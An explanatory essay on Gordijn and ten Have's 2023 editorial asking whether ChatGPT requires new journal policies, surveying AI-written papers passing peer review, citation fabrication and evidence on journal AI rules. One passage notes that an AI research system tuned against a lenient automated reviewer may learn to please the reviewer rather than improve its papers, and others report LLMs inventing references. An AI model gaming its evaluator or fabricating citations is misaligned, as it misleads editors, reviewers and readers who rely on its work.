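# Gordijn and ten Have's 2023 editorial "ChatGPT: evolution or revolution?"

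## What the editorial says and what it leaves out

"ChatGPT: evolution or revolution?" is a two-page editorial by Bert Gordijn and Henk ten Have, ethicists who edit the journal *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*. It opens the journal's first issue of 2023. Gordijn and ten Have wrote it only weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and they wanted to know whether academic journals now needed new policies on what authors, reviewers and editors may do and must declare. They tentatively concluded that most journals could probably cope with the policies they already had.

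### Chatbots, peer review and editorials

*Overview of Chatbots with special emphasis on artificial intelligence-enabled ChatGPT* defines a chatbot as an automated program that simulates conversation with human users. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in passages that people have written, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it would respond to a request instead of continuing it.

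The finished chatbot composes its answers in the same way, piece by piece. This makes it fluent, but it can also make it wrong, as Gordijn and ten Have soon found. A likely next word is not necessarily true, and the ChatGPT of December 2022 did not look anything up.

Journals choose what to publish through peer review. An editor decides whether a submitted manuscript merits review and, if so, asks other researchers in the field to assess it. Their reports usually lead to a rejection or a list of changes, and the editor makes the final decision. Reviewers judge the argument and the evidence. They can seldom find out how the author arrived at the wording, which is one reason a program that writes plausible academic prose concerns editors.

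Journal editors usually write editorials themselves, to introduce an issue or take a position, and publish them without outside review. An editorial is an opinion piece, and its weight depends on its writers' experience and the evidence they present.

### The journal and its two editors

The European Society for Philosophy of Medicine and Healthcare (ESPMH) has published *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* in association with Springer since 1998, according to the society's page on the journal. It comes out four times a year and emphasizes European approaches to bioethics and the philosophy of medicine. The publisher's overview says the journal covers health care from a wide range of disciplines, from logic and metaphysics to sociology and law, and gives a median time of 13 days from submission to first decision. It also lists Gordijn and ten Have as editors-in-chief, so they would have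 had to deal with any new rules for the journal themselves.

Gordijn is professor and director of the Institute of Ethics at Dublin City University (DCU). He studied philosophy and history in Utrecht, Strasbourg and Freiburg, and took doctorates in philosophy at Freiburg in 1995 and in bioethics at Nijmegen in 2003, according to *Bert Gordijn*, a profile by the ADAPT Centre, where he is a funded investigator. He has sat on advisory panels and expert committees for bodies including UNESCO, the European Patent Organisation and the Irish Department of Health. He was interested in technology long before ChatGPT, and DCU reported his inaugural lecture under the heading *How can we steer technological developments in a desirable direction?* (2009). He was also interested in publishing before the editorial. His list of works on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes a 2017 piece in the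 journal, "Publication ethics: science versus commerce".

Ten Have studied medicine and philosophy in the Netherlands. He worked in a pathology laboratory in Leiden and as a physician in Rotterdam's municipal health services before he became a professor, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *henk ten have*. He was professor of philosophy at Maastricht from 1982 to 1991 and then of medical ethics at Nijmegen, according to frommann-holzboog's biography *Henk ten Have*. In September 2003 he moved to UNESCO in Paris to direct its Division of Ethics of Science and Technology. He directed the Center for Healthcare Ethics at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh from 2010 until he retired in 2019. His books, listed in Universidad Anáhuac's *Henk ten Have*, include *Global Bioethics* (2016) and, with Maria do Céu Patrão Neves, a *Dictionary of Global Bioethics* (2021).

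### A column and a sonnet

The editorial draws on ChatGPT's first month of public use. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", to collect users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. More than a million people tried it in the following week. Gordijn and ten Have entered their own prompts on 19 December and accessed their web sources on 23 December, so they cannot have finished the text before then.

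Gordijn and ten Have had little research to draw on. Only one of their seven references is an academic study of LLMs, a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the ethical and social risks of language models. It predates ChatGPT. The rest are OpenAI's announcement, two news items from *Nature*, a BBC report, a *New York Times* column by the economist Paul Krugman and a *Forbes* article about a retired Go player.

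The editors also tried ChatGPT themselves. They asked it to imitate Thomas Friedman, an opinion columnist at the *New York Times*, in a column on present-day Greece's ambivalence about its ancient glory. It started answering after a couple of seconds, and the column opened with the narrator wandering through the streets of modern Athens. Gordijn and ten Have thought it a "well-designed little piece of writing", fluent and pleasant to read. They then had the chatbot turn the column into a Shakespearean sonnet. They write that playing around like this was great fun, and that it is hard to suppress a feeling of awe on a first encounter.

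With further use, the editors noticed that ChatGPT made odd factual mistakes and recycled phrases from its earlier answers, which they found slightly annoying. They give no example of a mistake, but the lines they quote include a recycled phrase, which they do not point out. The column's narrator cannot help but "feel a sense of ambivalence" about the city, and the sonnet's speaker must "feel a sense of ambivalence within". The sonnet also departs from the Shakespearean form, which has ten syllables a line. "Amidst the ancient ruins that lay scattered here" has twelve by an ordinary count.

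The trial provides little evidence about academic publishing. Both of the prompts the editors report were literary, and imitating a well-known style particularly suits an LLM. The editors do not report asking ChatGPT to summarise a body of literature, supply references or construct a philosophical argument, as contributors to their journal do. They date and attribute each quotation from the chatbot ("answer by ChatGPT on 19 Dec. 2022"), so readers can tell which words came from ChatGPT.

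### The question and the answer

By late December 2022, other writers were asking what ChatGPT would do to student essays, programmers' jobs and knowledge workers in general. Gordijn and ten Have mention these debates but focus on whether the fast progress of LLMs means that editors of academic journals must draw up new policies specifically for the challenges LLMs pose. They offer only "a few preliminary thoughts", and hold that the answer depends in part on whether one sees the technology as evolutionary or revolutionary.

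On the evolutionary view, ChatGPT is another step in the gradual development of scientific instruments, a tool academics can use to look things up, start a draft or brainstorm. On the revolutionary view, LLMs may soon write papers that pass peer review in respectable journals, and AI systems might in the longer term take over whole areas of research.

Gordijn and ten Have lean towards the evolutionary view. They describe this as an intuitive, common-sense assessment, to be relied on until someone carries out a foresight study, a systematic investigation of how a technology may develop and what effects it may have. They see risks to research integrity, including plagiarism and fraud, but think that most professional journals probably have policies robust enough to handle them. They say editors should check whether this is so and make adjustments "if and when necessary". Because they commit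 only to a leaning and a probability, contrary evidence could weaken their verdict more easily than refute it.

Gordijn and ten Have end by recommending the papers in the issue, all of them written, "to the best of our knowledge", by human authors. The remark reads as a joke with a serious side. The catalogue of the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library, lists 18 items in the issue. Thirteen are full articles, and the rest are the editorial, two short communications and two corrections. The subjects in Springer Medizin's contents list for *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* (2023) range from heritable genome editing and hospital hygiene to romantic love in medicine. One article, by Kris Vera Hartmann, Nadia Primc and Giovanni Rubeis, deals with AI-based technology for assisted living.

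Articles in a quarterly commonly take months to get from submission to print, so most of these authors had probably finished writing before the public could use ChatGPT. That made the editors' assurance fairly safe, but they don't mention using detection software or asking the authors. An editor who wanted to give the same assurance a year later would have needed to do one or the other.

### Patients, authorship and other omissions

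Gordijn and ten Have take no position on AI in medicine, though the journal's name might lead a reader to expect one. They make no claim about diagnosis, treatment or patients. The users they have in mind are academics who do research and write papers, and their concern about factual inaccuracies is about what ends up in a journal. Citing the editorial for or against the use of chatbots in the clinic would therefore misrepresent it.

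Gordijn and ten Have also do not discuss whether a chatbot can be an author. This is the more surprising gap, because the question follows naturally from the revolutionary view. If an LLM writes a paper that passes peer review, somebody has to decide whose name goes on it and who will answer for its errors. Gordijn and ten Have imagine such a paper but do not address these questions. In closing, they refer to "human authors", which presupposes that nonhuman authors are at least conceivable, but they do not argue the point either way.

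The editorial also omits some practical matters. The editors quote no existing policy, not even their own journal's, so readers cannot check the claim of robustness against any actual wording. They do not propose a disclosure statement in which authors would declare whether and how they used AI. They also don't discuss reviewers and editors as possible users, although a reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a chatbot creates a different problem from an author who drafts with one. Two pages leave little room, and Gordijn returned to journal policy in October 2023 as co-author of a joint statement by editors of bioethics and humanities journals.

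### The July 2023 editorial on medical AI

Gordijn and ten Have did turn to medicine that summer in another two-page editorial, *What's wrong with medical black box AI?*, published on 30 July 2023 in the journal's third issue. Three days earlier, the DCU Institute of Ethics had advertised a funded doctoral position on the ethics of LLMs.

A black box is an AI system whose inputs and outputs people can inspect, but they cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Berman Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University in China, uses the example of retinal images in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023). Developers feed a system many images, each correctly labelled as showing or not showing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Training adjusts the weights in the system's network until it matches images to labels as accurately as possible, and the developers then test it on further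 images whose correct labels they also know. The system may do very well on the test, yet the people who built it may be unable to explain why it classified a particular patient's retina as diseased.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) uses Anders Søgaard's terms to distinguish two forms of the problem. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal settings. Inference opacity means they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Inference opacity is the obstacle when a patient asks, "Why do you think I have this?"

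The July editorial has four references. One is Chan's article, which directly follows the editorial in the printed issue, on pages 285 to 292. Another is "High-performance medicine", a 2019 article by the cardiologist Eric Topol on the convergence of human and artificial intelligence. The other two are a 2020 paper by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm on AI diagnostics that patients can contest, and a 2023 paper by Bertalan Meskó and Topol on the need for regulators to oversee LLMs in health care.

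Chan thinks doctors should mostly avoid black boxes, even reliable ones. Doctors who cannot explain a diagnosis are less able to overcome a patient's disbelief. If they cannot explain a recommendation, they are also less able to help the patient choose a treatment or persevere with it through side effects. Chan makes exceptions for patients in dire straits and for doctors who use the AI as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, and can confirm its suggestions independently. Chan also discusses an objection from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors already prescribe lithium although nobody can explain why it works.

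## Is ChatGPT an evolution or a revolution?

The editorial's advice to journals depends on whether ChatGPT is an evolution or a revolution. Gordijn and ten Have give each view a short section and then choose between them in a single sentence, so readers have to work out some of the reasoning themselves.

### The two views

On the evolutionary view, ChatGPT is "just another tool in the ever-growing toolbox" of academics. Gordijn and ten Have suggest using it as a search engine that answers a question directly instead of pointing to sources. People who fear a blank page could have it write a very first draft, and others could brainstorm with it. Citing OpenAI's own announcement, the editors also note that ChatGPT sometimes gives incorrect answers, is too sensitive to small changes in phrasing, rambles, and fails to clarify ambiguous requests. Incorrect answers do the most harm when ChatGPT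 is used as a search engine, because the reader has no source to check them against.

The editors expect LLMs and scientists' working habits to change together, in a "co-evolution" that would ideally produce more specialised and trustworthy models.

The case for a revolution starts with the speed of progress. The editors concede that ChatGPT is not yet better at writing papers than the world's most renowned scientists, which is an odd standard because hardly any human author meets it. Given the recent pace of progress, though, they consider it "only wise to prepare" for an LLM that can soon write papers that pass peer review in respectable journals. In the longer term, they suggest, AI might take over whole areas of research. They support this with an analogy to games. Few people at first believed computers would ever beat the best humans at chess, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion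 Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and three years later Lee retired, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

One could hold both the evolutionary and the revolutionary view. They differ about pace (gradual or sudden) and also about role (tool or author), and a technology could improve in small, unremarkable steps and still end up writing whole papers. The evolutionary view also mostly describes ChatGPT as it was in December 2022, while the revolutionary view mostly describes its successors.

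### The argument

Gordijn and ten Have do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether journals need new policies depends partly on whether LLMs are evolutionary or revolutionary.
2. A well-founded answer would take a systematic foresight study. Until there is one, editors have to rely on common sense.
3. ChatGPT in its current state is of limited use to researchers, and it has significant downsides.
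4. So the evolutionary view is closer to the truth.

The editors then add that existing policies are probably adequate, which is a claim about journals more than about LLMs.

### Small steps, large numbers

Submission figures suggest that journals may need to change their rules even if ChatGPT is an evolution rather than a revolution. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and that the journal's editors attribute nearly all of the increase to heavily AI-written manuscripts. It also cites work by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who used a detector to look for AI-written passages in economics papers. The detector flagged almost no papers from 2022, but the share flagged has since risen to roughly a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers and nearly half of economics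 papers on the preprint server arXiv. Detectors make mistakes, but the near-zero figure for 2022 suggests that false alarms explain little of the rise.

One of the ordinary uses on the editors' list is having a chatbot write a first draft. Any author who does this finishes sooner and can submit more often, without anything revolutionary having to happen.

Conferences are under pressure too. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Chatbots cannot account for all of that growth, because AI conferences also grow with their field. Full automation would make things worse. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*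 (2026) cites an estimate of $15 a paper for the AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to finished manuscript. It also finds that acceptance rates at AI conferences are very stable. If a conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, anyone who submits extra weak papers increases the number of places available to the other papers.

The best defense of the editorial is that reviewing can speed up too. At the 2026 AAAI conference, an AI system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that surveyed authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. But a journal that wants to do the same needs a rule for it, and reviewers are already using AI without waiting for one. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a detector's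 finding that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

Another reply is that new policies would have achieved little. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' AI policies have neither produced reliable disclosure nor restrained AI-assisted writing. This evidence may excuse the editors for not rushing, but it does not show that gradual change puts little strain on the rules.

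### Waiting for a foresight study

Foresight studies often use scenarios. *How Superintelligence Affects Human Health*, for example, describes several possible futures for AI and public health and draws policy implications from each. A study of academic publishing could compare a scenario in which LLMs remain writing aids with one in which they produce most submissions, and identify which journal rules would work in both.

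Gordijn and ten Have are right that they had no foresight study, but intuition was not their only alternative. They could have asked ChatGPT for an abstract in their own field, with references, and checked the references. They could also have compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes, which requires no forecast. A journal wastes some effort if it writes a policy it turns out not to need, but it may publish fabricated work if it lacks one it does need.

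In Gordijn and ten Have's defence, a rule written in the last week of December 2022 would have covered a product about four weeks old. A full study would have taken much longer than the editorial, and the models would have changed in the meantime. Relying on common sense for now is reasonable, provided that somebody reviews the question later, as promised.

### Judging by the first version

The premise about ChatGPT's limited use is qualified by the phrase "in its current state", but a policy adopted in 2023 would apply to manuscripts written with the models of 2024 and 2025. The editors know this, since in the preceding paragraph they call it wise to prepare for a near-term model that can get papers through peer review. It is hard to see how assessing the current model prepares anyone for that one. Their chess example raises the same problem, because the sceptics who underestimated chess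 computers were also judging by the machines of their time.

On a charitable reading, the advice to prepare belongs to the revolutionary view, which the editors describe but do not adopt. They also recommend reviewing policies and adjusting them when necessary. A journal can change its instructions to authors fairly quickly, so waiting does little harm.

That answer is decent, but it assumes that editors will notice when adjustment becomes necessary. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, admits that journals and conferences usually lack tools that reliably detect AI-generated contributions, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. An editor could therefore have passed that point without knowing it.

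### The first papers to pass review

The editorial's most testable claim is its forecast of an LLM whose papers pass peer review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented test. It describes an improved version of the AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers.

The system starts from a broad topic, proposes ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then writes and runs the code for its experiments in four stages: getting a basic version working, tuning the settings, carrying out the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see what each contributes. At every stage it tries several variants in parallel, sets aside or repairs those that crash, and builds on the best. Finally it writes the paper, while a model that can read images checks the figures.

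Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results. The workshop received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% and above the acceptance threshold. The other two fell below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as agreed in advance with the organisers.

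No human edited the text, code or results, but the team picked three ideas from about forty that the system generated. The system ran each idea several times, and the team submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and they did not measure how often it would.

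The workshop was also an easy test. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the later account in *Nature*, that it accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. If every paper had an independent 70% chance, at least one of three would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The student might need a semester, though, while Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, put the AI's time at 15 hours and its cost at around $140.

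The accepted paper tested whether a penalty added during training helps a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways, and found no significant improvement. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data might overlap with the training data, which would make the results much less reliable. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and the text contradicted another figure. One of the three reviewers chose a confidence rating defined as quite likely not having understood central parts of the paper. So the forecast can come true even if the papers are not very good, which is arguably the worse outcome for an editor.

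Another AI system has passed a more selective review, though with more human help. Intology said that its AI, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Humans verified the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers, according to Scientific American. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about one in five (ACL, 2025). The leading conferences are the most prestigious places to publish in computer science. Acceptance at one, less than three years after the editorial, is therefore close to publication in the "respectable journals" it mentions.

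A test at an actual journal had the opposite result. In October 2026, 林's *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* described how the journalist Benjamin Skuse had prepared two AI-made manuscripts on optics for the journal *IEEE Access*, with its agreement. For one, Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to describe research that nobody had done. One checking tool flagged 12 invented references, and another could not verify 24. The other manuscript came from FARS, an automated research system that ran real computations. It contained no invented references but relied heavily on preprints, and the editor noticed meaningless figure labels that the software had missed. Neither manuscript reached peer review. But the editor knew this was a test and probably looked harder than usual.

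On this evidence, the forecast has come true in machine learning and related fields, though with human selection or assistance. The AI Scientist ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so current systems can do at least as much. Its results are weak evidence of what AI can do in philosophy or bioethics, where there is usually no experiment for a computer to run.

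### What chess and Go can show

The larger claim, that AI might take over whole areas of research, rests on the analogy with chess and Go. The analogy's weak point is that games have fixed rules and a clear result. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because a program can always work out who won. Research has no final score, so a paper can look fine for years before someone finds the error. Asking a good question may also matter more than getting a correct answer.

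Peer review provides a kind of score, but it is noisy. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, that measured how much human reviewers agreed on the same submissions. The reviewers reached a balanced accuracy of 66%, the average of their success rates on accepted and rejected papers. Guessing would give about 50%. An automated reviewer built for the AI Scientist also scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to have been in its training data.

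The best defence of the analogy with AlphaGo is that the editorial's near-term forecast is about passing peer review, and a developer with an automated reviewer can score thousands of drafts much as AlphaGo scored games. Lu and colleagues find that the AI Scientist's papers earn higher scores when it runs on newer models. But the automated reviewer is lenient: it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment wrongly accepted 17%. A system that improves its scores with such a reviewer may be learning what the reviewer accepts rather than how to write better papers. The analogy is stronger in formal mathematics, where a program can check a proof line by line and the result is as definite as the result of a game.

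The developers have made the editors' argument from games more generally. Sakana AI states that once a new capability starts to work in machine learning, it "becomes superhuman surprisingly soon". Lu and colleagues write more cautiously in *Nature* that they expect rapid progress, but that some weaknesses, such as confident errors, have been surprisingly hard to remove. They leave open whether AI can make great conceptual leaps.

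Researchers still disagree on the question Gordijn and ten Have posed. Clune expects a short period of "slop and garbage", followed by AI systems that do science far better than humans. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, expects humans to keep scrutinising and contributing to the work, which is close to the editors' idea of co-evolution.

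### Gordijn's three questions about nanotechnology

Gordijn had already examined a similar disagreement, about nanotechnology, in *Nanoethics* (2005). That debate had split into "utopian dreams" and "apocalyptic nightmares". Both sides drew on the engineer Eric Drexler's early idea of molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Optimists expected assemblers to end hunger and disease, while pessimists feared the "grey goo" scenario, in which they would escape control and consume the biosphere. Gordijn objected that each side considered only the benefits or only the dangers, and that both relied on an outdated idea, since Drexler no longer thought self-replicating assemblers necessary.

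Gordijn has kept to a middle position on AI. The editorial "The future of AI: navigating between fear and euphoria" (Gordijn, 2024) appeared in that year's third issue of *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*.

The 2005 paper offers a method in place of the two visions. It begins by choosing a specific field of research, because nanotechnology as a whole has too many purposes for a single verdict. It then asks three questions:

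1. Are the field's aims worth pursuing?
2. Will the research actually contribute to achieving them?
3. Can the ethical problems that come with it be justified or overcome?

If the answer to any of them is no, researchers should change course or even stop.

Gordijn's example is nanomedicine. Better prevention, diagnosis and treatment are clearly valuable aims. Enhancing healthy people is more doubtful, because nobody has clear criteria for what counts as an improvement, and health care has more urgent uses for scarce resources. On the second question, the scientific literature showed progress in diagnosis and drug delivery, but none in enhancement. For the third, Gordijn recommends studying the nature, size and probability of the risks in the particular field so people can find ways to deal with them.

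### The three questions applied to LLMs

Gordijn and ten Have did not use this method in the 2023 editorial, so applying it to LLMs in scholarship means answering on Gordijn's behalf, and Gordijn might answer differently. The method rules out asking about LLMs in general, so this section separately considers using them to help a scholar draft a paper and using them to produce papers without a human author.

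Help with drafting has two good aims: saving time and sparing people who write in a second language some of the work of polishing their English. Padding a list of publications is not an aim worth pursuing. The technology clearly makes writing faster, but the rise in submissions at *Organization Science* is not evidence that papers have improved. Software can catch many invented references, as the *IEEE Access* test showed. The extra work for reviewers is harder to overcome, because each author gains from a quicker draft while the added work falls on the journal. The answer for drafting is probably yes, with conditions.

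Automated papers also have a worthwhile aim if they add to knowledge. The second question is harder to answer. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of their three manuscripts met the standard of a leading conference, and the accepted one may have had unreliable data. Newer models will do better, so the answer needs regular revision. The third question is harder still while editors cannot reliably tell which papers are automated. By Gordijn's test, a journal in 2026 would have reason not to publish such papers, at least in fields where nobody can check the results independently.

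The method would have helped the editorial because it does not require deciding whether a technology is evolutionary or revolutionary, and it offers a way to proceed without the missing foresight study. Gordijn wrote in 2005 that nobody can predict technology in detail, but that the existing literature often supports a well-argued estimate of what a field will achieve. Gordijn also wanted the ethical debate to start as early as possible, not after a technology was in use and something had gone wrong. That is more demanding than the editorial's advice to adjust policies "if and when necessary".

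## Were existing journal policies enough?

Gordijn and ten Have thought that most professional journals probably already had policies robust enough for the problems ChatGPT would cause, but they called it "vital" to review the extent to which this was true. They named four risks of an "overly naive deployment" of the chatbot: factual inaccuracies, plagiarism, fraud and copyright infringements.

The editors do not say what makes a policy robust. They could mean that it forbids misconduct, or that the journal can also detect violations and act on them. On the evidence since 2023, the old policies forbade most of what worried the editors, but journals have had great difficulty enforcing them.

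### Factual inaccuracy

A factual inaccuracy is a false statement in a paper, whether or not the author knows it is false. With LLMs, the usual example is a reference to an article that does not exist. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invented 35 of the 176 citations (19.9%) in literature reviews it wrote on three mental disorders. The share was 6% for major depressive disorder, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Some of the invented citations were hard to spot. Thirty-three had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Newer chatbots can search for sources, so they probably invent fewer.

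Journals already held authors responsible for the accuracy of their papers, wherever an error came from. Since 2013, for example, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had expected every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Journals also issued corrections and retracted papers whose findings were unreliable, regardless of the cause.

Most faulty references used to have a wrong year or a garbled title, because inventing a whole article took effort and a motive. Now a hurried author using an LLM can cite a nonexistent article by accident, and few reviewers look up every reference. Reviewers can also miss more conspicuous problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* gives the extreme example of a review article on spermatogonial stem cells, which a Frontiers journal published and then retracted over its AI-generated figures.

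### Plagiarism

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. An author would be plagiarizing if they asked a chatbot for a paragraph on the history of informed consent and printed an answer that closely followed a textbook passage. Journals prohibited plagiarism long before 2023, and many used text-matching software to compare manuscripts with published work.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, warn that LLMs can "even outright plagiarise". The author in the example may never have seen the textbook, in which case they could not credit it. Text-matching software might catch the copied passage, but an LLM can just as easily put the same idea in new words, which the software would probably miss.

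More often, the chatbot's paragraph does not copy any particular writer. The words are not the author's, but nobody else has lost credit for them. *Delving Into PubMed Records* reports that some commentators considered any use of ChatGPT in writing a paper to be plagiarism, while the rules that have since emerged permit it if the author acknowledges it. The traditional definition of plagiarism did not settle that disagreement, which left a gap in the old policies that journals could close only by stating what they would allow.

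### Fraud

Fraud is deliberate deception, such as reporting an experiment that nobody carried out, and it does not require a chatbot. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* examines 12 proven fakes, including papers from 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Many fakes come from paper mills, businesses that sell finished manuscripts to people who need publications. According to *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025), these businesses now use AI to produce papers in large numbers, and their customers include students, scientists and physicians under career pressure.

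Bans on fabricated data clearly cover such papers. An LLM makes the papers cheaper to produce and harder to recognise, because a mill no longer has to reuse a template for many customers. In the *IEEE Access* test, invented references exposed the manuscript about nonexistent research, but a more careful fraudster would have replaced them with real ones.

### Copyright infringement

Copyright infringement means using a protected work without permission where the law requires it. Unlike plagiarism, it can occur even when the source is credited. If a researcher asks a chatbot for a patient questionnaire and it reproduces a protected one, printing the whole questionnaire could infringe copyright even if a footnote cites the original. Publishing agreements commonly required authors to confirm that their work was original and that they had permission to use other people's material. These clauses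 still apply, but an author who does not recognise the questionnaire will not know to seek permission.

AI companies and copyright owners have a separate dispute over whether the companies may copy protected books and articles to train their models. A journal cannot settle that dispute in its instructions to authors. An author could use an unlawfully trained model to write a paragraph that infringes nothing. The editors mention only the "deployment" of ChatGPT, which suggests that they had copying by authors in mind.

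### Most leading journals wrote new rules

Many journals soon wrote policies on AI rather than rely on their existing ones. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Lund and Naheem (2023) looked up the AI policies of the 300 top-ranked journals in the SCImago index on 1 April 2023, about three months after Gordijn and ten Have wrote their editorial. They found that 176 (58.7%) had one. Of these, 170 let authors use tools like ChatGPT to improve a manuscript and six banned them. Nearly all ruled out listing a chatbot as an author.

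The figure overstates how many editors had considered the matter separately, because some publishers set one policy for all their journals. Nature Publishing Group, Elsevier and Cell Press account for 85 of the 176. Policies were less common outside the natural sciences (46.9% against 71.3%), so a philosophy journal without one was not unusual. Lund and Naheem looked only at leading journals, and only at what their policies said, so we cannot tell from their survey whether authors complied or whether the old rules had failed.

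Journals kept adopting rules on authors' use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 highly cited journals in January 2025. About 70% had such rules: 3,556 journals required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and two allowed it without mandatory disclosure. By October nearly 800 more required disclosure, raising the share with rules to roughly 85%.

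### How common AI-assisted writing is

We need to know how many authors use LLMs in their writing before we can tell whether journals can enforce a disclosure rule. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated this from word counts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

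Kobak and colleagues counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 contained each word. They extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to predict the figures for 2024, and looked for words that were much more common than predicted. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that LLMs had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining many such words raised this minimum estimate to 13.5%, or about 200,000 papers a year.

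This is a lower bound, because an LLM-edited abstract need not contain any of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, therefore refined the method and applied it to nearly 1.2 million full papers. Let β be the share of papers written with LLM help, *p* the share of human-written papers that contain a certain word, and *r* the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers with the word is then

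*q* = (1 − β)*p* + β*r*.

Nobody can observe *r* directly, but it cannot be more than 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The difference is 17 percentage points, which makes the minimum for β 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. If we use a large set of words instead, almost every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one of them, so the minimum comes close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that share at 89% for full papers by December 2025.

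The estimate depends on a prediction of how people would have written in 2025 without LLMs, and that prediction gets less reliable every year. Some authors have probably picked up the chatbots' vocabulary, while others avoid it.

Using AI to help with wording is not misconduct, and most journals with AI policies allow help with writing and editing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of the 2025 papers from mainly non-English-speaking countries had LLM help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries, as one would expect if many authors use LLMs to translate or polish their English. Their method can't show whether a particular paper had LLM help, so an editor can't use it to catch an author who didn't disclose it.

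### What the new policies changed

He and Bu tested whether journals' AI policies affect what authors do. They estimated the proportion of AI-written content in 5.2 million abstracts, published between January 2021 and June 2025, from the frequencies of adjectives. This proportion rose at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

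The finding is less damning than the title of their paper suggests, because a rule under which authors may use AI but should disclose it is not meant to reduce its use. Disclosure is the more relevant test, and it was very rare. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then there were still about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Holzwarth and colleagues' higher estimates would widen that gap. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers were in journals with AI policies, which is close to those journals' share of the sample, so there is little sign that the policies increased disclosure.

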